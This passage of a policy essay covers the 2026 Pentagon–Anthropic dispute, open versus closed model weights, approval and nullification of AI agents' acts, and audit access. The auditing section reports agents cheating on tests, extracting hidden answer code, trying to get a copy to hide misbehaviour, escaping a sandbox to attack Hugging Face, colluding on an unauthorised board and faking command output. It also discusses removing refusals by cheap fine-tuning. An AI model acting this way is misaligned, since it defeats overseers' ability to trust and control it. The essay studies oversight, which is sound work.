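On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until the afternoon of the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. In early March Hegseth formally designated the company a risk under two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

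On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, ruled largely for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She also found that the threat to use the Defense Production Act made little sense if Hegseth believed Anthropic was dangerous, since the Act would have treated it as essential. Lin set aside the designation under one of the two laws and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). But on 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

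The department has meanwhile moved to other suppliers. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported in September that the department was already deploying versions of other leading models tuned for military use. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that by early October it had stopped using Anthropic's tools, including Claude, which it had used for intelligence analysis through a system called Maven.

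On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that sided with the executive.

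### What the dispute says about closed models

Anthropic's refusal didn't stop the department from using AI. Hegseth told the company in February that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and within about seven months the department had left. A government can therefore get round one closed developer's refusal for roughly the cost of moving to another. In this case the move cost far more than 2,000 dollars and came with a public argument and two lawsuits. The cost would rise much further only if the other developers refused too, and the dispute gave them reasons not to. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that any replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

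The government also has a serious argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (MeriTalk). Unlike Amodei, elected officials answer to voters for how they use the armed forces.

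A law-following agent partly avoids this objection. It would refuse only illegal orders, so in principle it could accept a contract for all lawful uses. A conflict would arise when the agent judged an order illegal and the department's lawyers disagreed.

A secretary might then use the appeals court's reasoning to argue that training an agent to refuse orders it considers illegal is also manipulation that denies its function. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Henderson would limit "manipulate" to deceptive and subversive acts, which would exclude a refusal that the developer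 openly announced.

### What it leaves open about weights

Lin found that the two prohibitions in dispute were purely contractual, that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, and that it could not see how the department used Claude. The department wanted different contract terms, which did not require anyone to remove a trained refusal, so the case is not evidence of how long such a refusal would last once a government wanted it removed. The department also did not ask for anything it considered illegal. Hegseth didn't carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so the courts did not have to decide whether the act could be used to force a developer to retrain a model.

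The department's stated fears do concern the weights. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the case for the designation, warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the model might contain backdoors. Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the department is running it, and that the department and its cloud providers test each new version before use. The government did not rebut this in Lin's court. The appeals court's majority was less reassured, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the department can't keep using old ones that "remain trapped in amber".

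Published weights would have eased both fears. The department could have searched the file for backdoors, kept a version it trusted, and trained its own updates without waiting for a supplier. *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, in Business Law Today, describes a general need for military AI systems that the department can modify and upgrade. But the department could also have trained away the model's refusals. With an open model under an MIT licence, it would have had no terms to renegotiate in February. The public learned of the disagreement because the department needed Anthropic's agreement, which it would not have needed with an open model.

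Openness helps when a government secretly pressures a developer. If the government orders a company to weaken the refusals in its next model and say nothing, customers of a closed model might not notice for months. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can repeat the tests run on the previous model. Tse and colleagues count this among the benefits of openness because it lets outsiders find differences between a developer's claims and a model's behaviour. The tests would probably miss a well-hidden backdoor, and they would not detect changes the government made to its own copy.

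### Approval before deployment and void acts

Fines and lawsuits have little effect on governments, so O'Keefe and colleagues' proposals matter most here. They propose requiring approval before an agent is deployed, and nullification, which would void an unapproved agent's official acts. Neither is in force. If both were, a government deciding whether to remove an agent's refusals would have to consider what the agent could achieve without approval, rather than how hard the refusals are to remove.

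If the law voided the acts of unapproved agents, such an agent might achieve very little through acts that depend on their legal effect. If it signed a prison release, the guards would have no valid order to open the gate. If it cancelled a pension, the pensioner would still be entitled to the money. When the AI warden forges a doctor's note, the medical staff escape liability because they relied on the note in good faith. If they knew that a warden's orders were legally void without proof of approval, they could not so easily claim good faith after failing to ask for it. The prisoner would then have somebody to sue, and the staff would have a reason to check before withholding the medicine.

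It does nothing about acts that work by physical force or in secret. If military agents steer a rival's bus off a bridge, the bus falls even if the order was invalid. If an agency reads citizens' messages unlawfully, voiding the search doesn't undo the reading, though a court might refuse to admit what the agency found as evidence. Only approval in advance could help with such acts, and only if somebody can stop the government from using an unapproved agent.

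An approval office inside the executive would have the expertise and could inspect classified systems. But if the president can dismiss its head, he can replace an official who withholds approval with one who will grant it. The government would also control the hardware that the office's evidence comes from.

Congress could refuse to pay for unapproved agents, which would work fairly well against a large programme with its own budget. It would work badly against an altered copy of a free model running on computers an agency already owns, because the copy would need little new funding and Congress would first have to find out about it.

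Courts are independent, but they act only when somebody sues, and people under secret surveillance usually don't know about it. The Anthropic cases suggest how fast courts might move. By April one court had blocked the government-wide ban on Claude while the litigation continued. That month the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It issued its final ruling in September, when the department was already moving its work elsewhere. Judges who hesitate to tell the military which supplier it may exclude would probably also hesitate to switch off an unapproved agent during a war, though they might give more weight to a prisoner's health or liberty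 than to a company's revenue.

The people and institutions who receive an agent's orders, such as guards, banks, hospitals, contractors and local police, could also act as a check, without having to win a lawsuit or discover a secret programme. They would only have to decline an order that arrives without proof of approval, and nullification would give them a legal reason to do so. A government that wanted to use an altered agent openly would then need the cooperation of many people again, as it did when officials carried out its orders. It is uncertain how many would insist on the proof, particularly if a superior were shouting at them to hurry. If agents also come to do the jobs of guards and bank clerks, the check will depend on who can alter those agents.

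## Evidence from closed models without publishing the weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the extortionist can use them as evidence of whether the agent would refuse to pay, and the hospital's director can use them to remove the refusal. A developer that keeps the weights private might still provide the evidence by letting people test the model through its ordinary interface, showing chosen auditors what happens inside it, or proving that the agent in use runs the weights the auditors examined. Suppose the hospital rents its agent from such a developer, and the extortionist wants to know whether the agent would pay.

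### Testing through the interface

Anyone with an account can send requests to a closed model and count its refusals, but only the developer can change its weights. If the extortionist tests the model this way, the developer may notice what he is doing. The extortionist also has to trust the developer that the replies come from the model the hospital uses.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much more auditors learn when they can see inside a model. In one experiment, they simulated a dishonest developer who answers a question with the model's answer to a different one. They trained detectors to spot the false answers, using 1,500 small models that each reply yes or no. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, detectors given only the replies scored about 0.5, however many questions were used. Adding the raw score behind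 each reply raised the result by 0.08 on average, and adding the models' internal layers raised it by roughly another 0.11.

These models take five numbers as input, and a language model's reply contains far more information than a yes or no. But a tester who doesn't know what the real model would have said can't easily recognise a plausible substitute. If the developer's software spotted the extortionist's tests and passed them to a stricter model, the extortionist would be counting that model's refusals.

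If the developer is honest, the interface may be enough to estimate an average. Goyal and colleagues also had detectors estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people. Access to the model's internals reduced the error by at most 0.03, while asking more questions reduced it by up to 0.10. The share of threats that make an agent pay, *q*, is also an average, so more test runs would probably improve an estimate of it more than access to the internals would.

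### Opening the model to auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan wrote with Miles Brundage and many others, distinguishes several levels of access. An auditor with black-box access can send requests and read the output. White-box access adds the model's activations, weights and architecture, and gray-box access lies in between. In January 2026, developers still decided what outsiders could see and seldom allowed more than black-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), by Charnock and colleagues, suggests white-box access for models much more capable than earlier ones, or when the decision to release a model depends on the tests.

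Auditors with deeper access to a model can find things that its replies do not reveal. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in which teams of auditors looked for an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team with only the interface did not.

Their experiment on lying suggests that auditors may not need the full weights. They trained detectors to distinguish lies from honest replies in four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. On average, a detector trained on 3,000 conversations without access to the model's internals scored 0.90. One trained on only 100 conversations, but with activations from the layer closest to the output, scored 0.92. With that layer and 3,000 conversations, the score was 0.98, and layers further from the output added almost nothing. A developer could therefore give auditors the activations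 from one layer and withhold the weights, which would provide much of the evidence without the means of removing a refusal.

The detectors did much worse on unfamiliar lies. Those that used all the layers and the most data scored an average of 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but 0.67 on other kinds. A detector trained on false invoices, for example, might miss a forged doctor's note. Publishing the weights would not solve this problem, because anyone who studied them would also have to train a detector on examples.

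### What auditors have found

In February and March 2026, the nonprofit METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before answering, and private information about how the company monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that these agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

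In June, METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, again with access to the model's raw reasoning. The model cheated on software tasks more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents during its own use of the model, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

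A third investigation followed in August, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research read about 1,300 records of the agents' work, including their raw reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat and 700 of them joined the attack. In more than 7 per cent of the records, agents faked the output of a command.

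Auditors who publish findings like these are more believable when they report that a model is safe. But they could mainly question models and read written reasoning and company records, which is well short of white-box access. They were looking for cheating and rogue behaviour, so their findings provide little evidence about whether a payments agent gives in to threats.

The companies also kept some control. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's June report, and METR warned readers not to treat it as robust formal oversight. In the spring assessment, the companies could not veto the report, but they could remove private information from it or drop out unannounced. Goyal and colleagues note that the August investigators had six days and seven agreed questions, and could not query the main model involved in the attack.

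Since then, some auditors have gained better access. In October Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't tell the public everything because some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they provide less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September.

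Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that auditors who test only the finished model miss problems that begin earlier, as the Hugging Face incident did. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the argument, but it also applies to refusals. If a government secretly ordered a developer to weaken them, an auditor who could watch training would be more likely to notice than one who tested only the result.

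### Trusting the auditor

The extortionist sees only the auditor's report. Suppose again that a quarter of agents are weak and give in to 20 per cent of threats, and that the rest never give in. He then starts with a *q* of 5 per cent. Suppose also that an honest auditor overlooks one weak agent in five and never faults a strong one. If the auditor finds nothing wrong, the chance that the agent is weak is

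(0.25 × 0.2) / (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75) ≈ 6 per cent,

which brings *q* down to about 1.3 per cent. That is below the 2 per cent at which a threat starts to pay, so he leaves the hospital alone.

Suppose he also thinks there is a one in five chance that the auditor would clear the agent whatever it found. A weak agent then has a 36 per cent chance of a clean report, *q* is about 2.1 per cent, and the threat is only just worth making. A small doubt about the auditor's honesty can therefore undo the benefit of a fairly good audit.

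AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out conditions meant to remove such doubts. It calls for AI companies not to own, govern or have other significant business with their evaluators, and for payment not to depend on the findings. It also calls for evaluators to disclose what access they had. An extortionist who reads that auditors had six days and could not question the main model can then judge how far to trust their report.

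An audit has a clear advantage over published weights because it gives the extortionist evidence about the agent without giving him a private copy to rehearse on. But he has to trust that the auditor searched for the agent's weakest point as hard as he would have.

### Tying the audit to the agent at work

A developer can show auditors one model and serve customers another, or retrain the model the week after the audit. Cryptographic proofs and signed hardware statements can expose this without revealing the weights. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the hidden weights, and the auditors confirm that it belongs to the model they examined. With each payment, the bank then demands evidence that the hospital's agent runs weights with the same fingerprint.

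Under this arrangement anyone can check that the weights match, but only the auditors can check how the model behaves. The extortionist has to rely on the auditors for the agent's behaviour, and on the mathematics or the chip's manufacturer for the match. The developer can still remove the refusal, but the altered model would have a different fingerprint, so the bank would reject its payments.

As with agent IDs, every new version of the model would need a new audit. If the developer updates the agent every two months and an audit takes three weeks, the hospital has to keep using the old version for those three weeks, even if someone has found a message that gets past its refusals.

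### How much closure protects

The value of these arrangements depends on a closed model's refusals being hard to remove. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that withholding a model's weights protects less than it seems to. He cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Gomes concludes that restricting downloads does nothing about this weakness in a closed model that customers can fine-tune.

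That experiment used a model that is now very old, and the result may not hold for services with better screening. Developers can also decline to sell fine-tuning. Bengio and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-5 as a model that customers could fine-tune and Anthropic's Claude 4 as one that customers could use but not fine-tune. They say safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models.

The provider can see the training, which matters more than its price. If the provider is as likely as the technician in the earlier example to report a director, using the service adds 200,000 dollars to the director's expected legal cost. That is slightly more than the 192,000 dollars per director that would deter the extortionist.

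None of this helps if the director can replace the agent with an altered open model for about a thousand dollars. Gomes argues more broadly that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards tools that nobody monitors. He cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Most of those employees probably wanted convenience, but a director who wanted to commit a crime could use the same tools. Bengio and colleagues are right that closed models are hard to alter, but this protects the hospital only if the bank refuses payments from any other agent.

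Someone could also steal the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, but the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none had happened, since a thief would have good reason to keep quiet. Bengio and colleagues also report that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, and that some of the necessary defences would take years to build.

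Someone who stole the weights could practice on a copy and alter it, while the hospital and the public would still have nothing to test. This would be worse for the refusal's credibility than publishing the weights. But a stolen copy wouldn't include the hospital's signing key, and a government able to steal a leading model would probably have more important uses for it than producing a false invoice.

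The developer can always retrain the model, and one change would reach every customer. If 500 hospitals rented the same payments agent, a coercer who controlled the developer could take a million dollars from each. A threat would then be worth making even if its chance of success were far below 2 per cent. The developer is probably harder to frighten than a hospital director, but it is a much more valuable target, particularly for a government.

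Gomes describes FlexHEG, a proposal that might take this power away from the developer. It would put an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that enforces rules about how people use the chip. Either the chip's owner or a group as large as a quorum of states could control the rules. If a group controlled them and allowed only audited weights, the developer could not switch to a retrained model without the group's consent. As with certified chips, however, older hardware would stay in use for years.

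### Between closed and open

Developers can also give outsiders more than an interface without publishing the weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose that how openly a model is released should depend on how safe its developer has shown it to be. They would leave most models open. For models above a safety threshold that are still useful to science, they suggest letting only approved researchers download the weights, much as the UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Other researchers could work in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can experiment with a model without getting its weights.

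Approved downloads are risky because a single leak makes the weights public. If 200 researchers hold copies and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking theirs, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87 per cent.

Meta's first Llama model leaked in 2023, about a week after the company began offering it to approved researchers.

A sandbox suits the hospital better, because many researchers can test the agent without being able to copy its weights. It also makes the extortionist less dependent on any one auditor. Suppose two groups clear the agent, and he has the same doubts about each as he had about the single auditor above. If their mistakes are independent, *q* falls from 2.1 per cent to about 0.8. But groups that use the same tests will tend to miss the same weaknesses, so the improvement would be smaller in practice. The developer still controls the sandbox, and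 could run a stricter model there unless required to prove which weights were running.

Özcan and colleagues also mention Deep-Lock, an early-stage method that encrypts the weights so that only someone with a key can modify the model. If people could run such a model but not alter it, publishing the encrypted weights would provide evidence of its refusals without giving people a way to remove them. But the hospital's machine would have to decrypt the weights to use them, so technicians might be able to copy them from its memory.

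A scheme that restricts only dangerous models would probably not cover the hospital's agent. A small model that matches invoices to deliveries is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, so its developer could publish it under almost any safety threshold. The agent's refusal is valuable because the agent has authority over the hospital's money, which a test of the model's abilities does not measure.

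The table below compares each arrangement with a closed model that outsiders cannot test, where the only evidence of refusal is the developer's word. It assumes that the agent refuses threats in ordinary tests, because good evidence that an agent gives in encourages threats. In the row on proof, the bank and everyone else who receives the agent's instructions reject any that arrive without proof. In the other rows, they accept instructions from any agent.

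| Arrangement | Outsider who can only write to the agent | Someone who threatens the owner | Dishonest owner | Government that commands the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, tested through the interface | Helps slightly: he can count refusals, but must trust the developer | No change: the owner can replace the agent | No change: he can replace the agent | No change: it can switch to another supplier |
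| Closed, with internals open to auditors | Helps: better evidence, and no copy to rehearse on | No change: the owner can replace the agent | No change: he can replace the agent | Helps slightly: auditors may notice secretly weakened refusals |
| Closed, in a sandbox for many researchers | Helps: he need not trust any single auditor | No change: the owner can replace the agent | No change: he can replace the agent | Helps slightly: more people may notice weakened refusals |
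| Closed and audited, with proof of the running weights | Helps: the audit covers the agent he writes to | Helps: the bank rejects a replacement | Helps: he has to deceive the agent or its provider | Helps with orders that others must accept; no change for force or secret acts |
| Published weights | Helps if no wording works; harms if rehearsal finds one that does | Harms slightly: alteration gets cheaper, but replacement was already cheap | Harms slightly: alteration gets cheaper, and no provider is watching | Harms: it can alter the agent without asking the developer |
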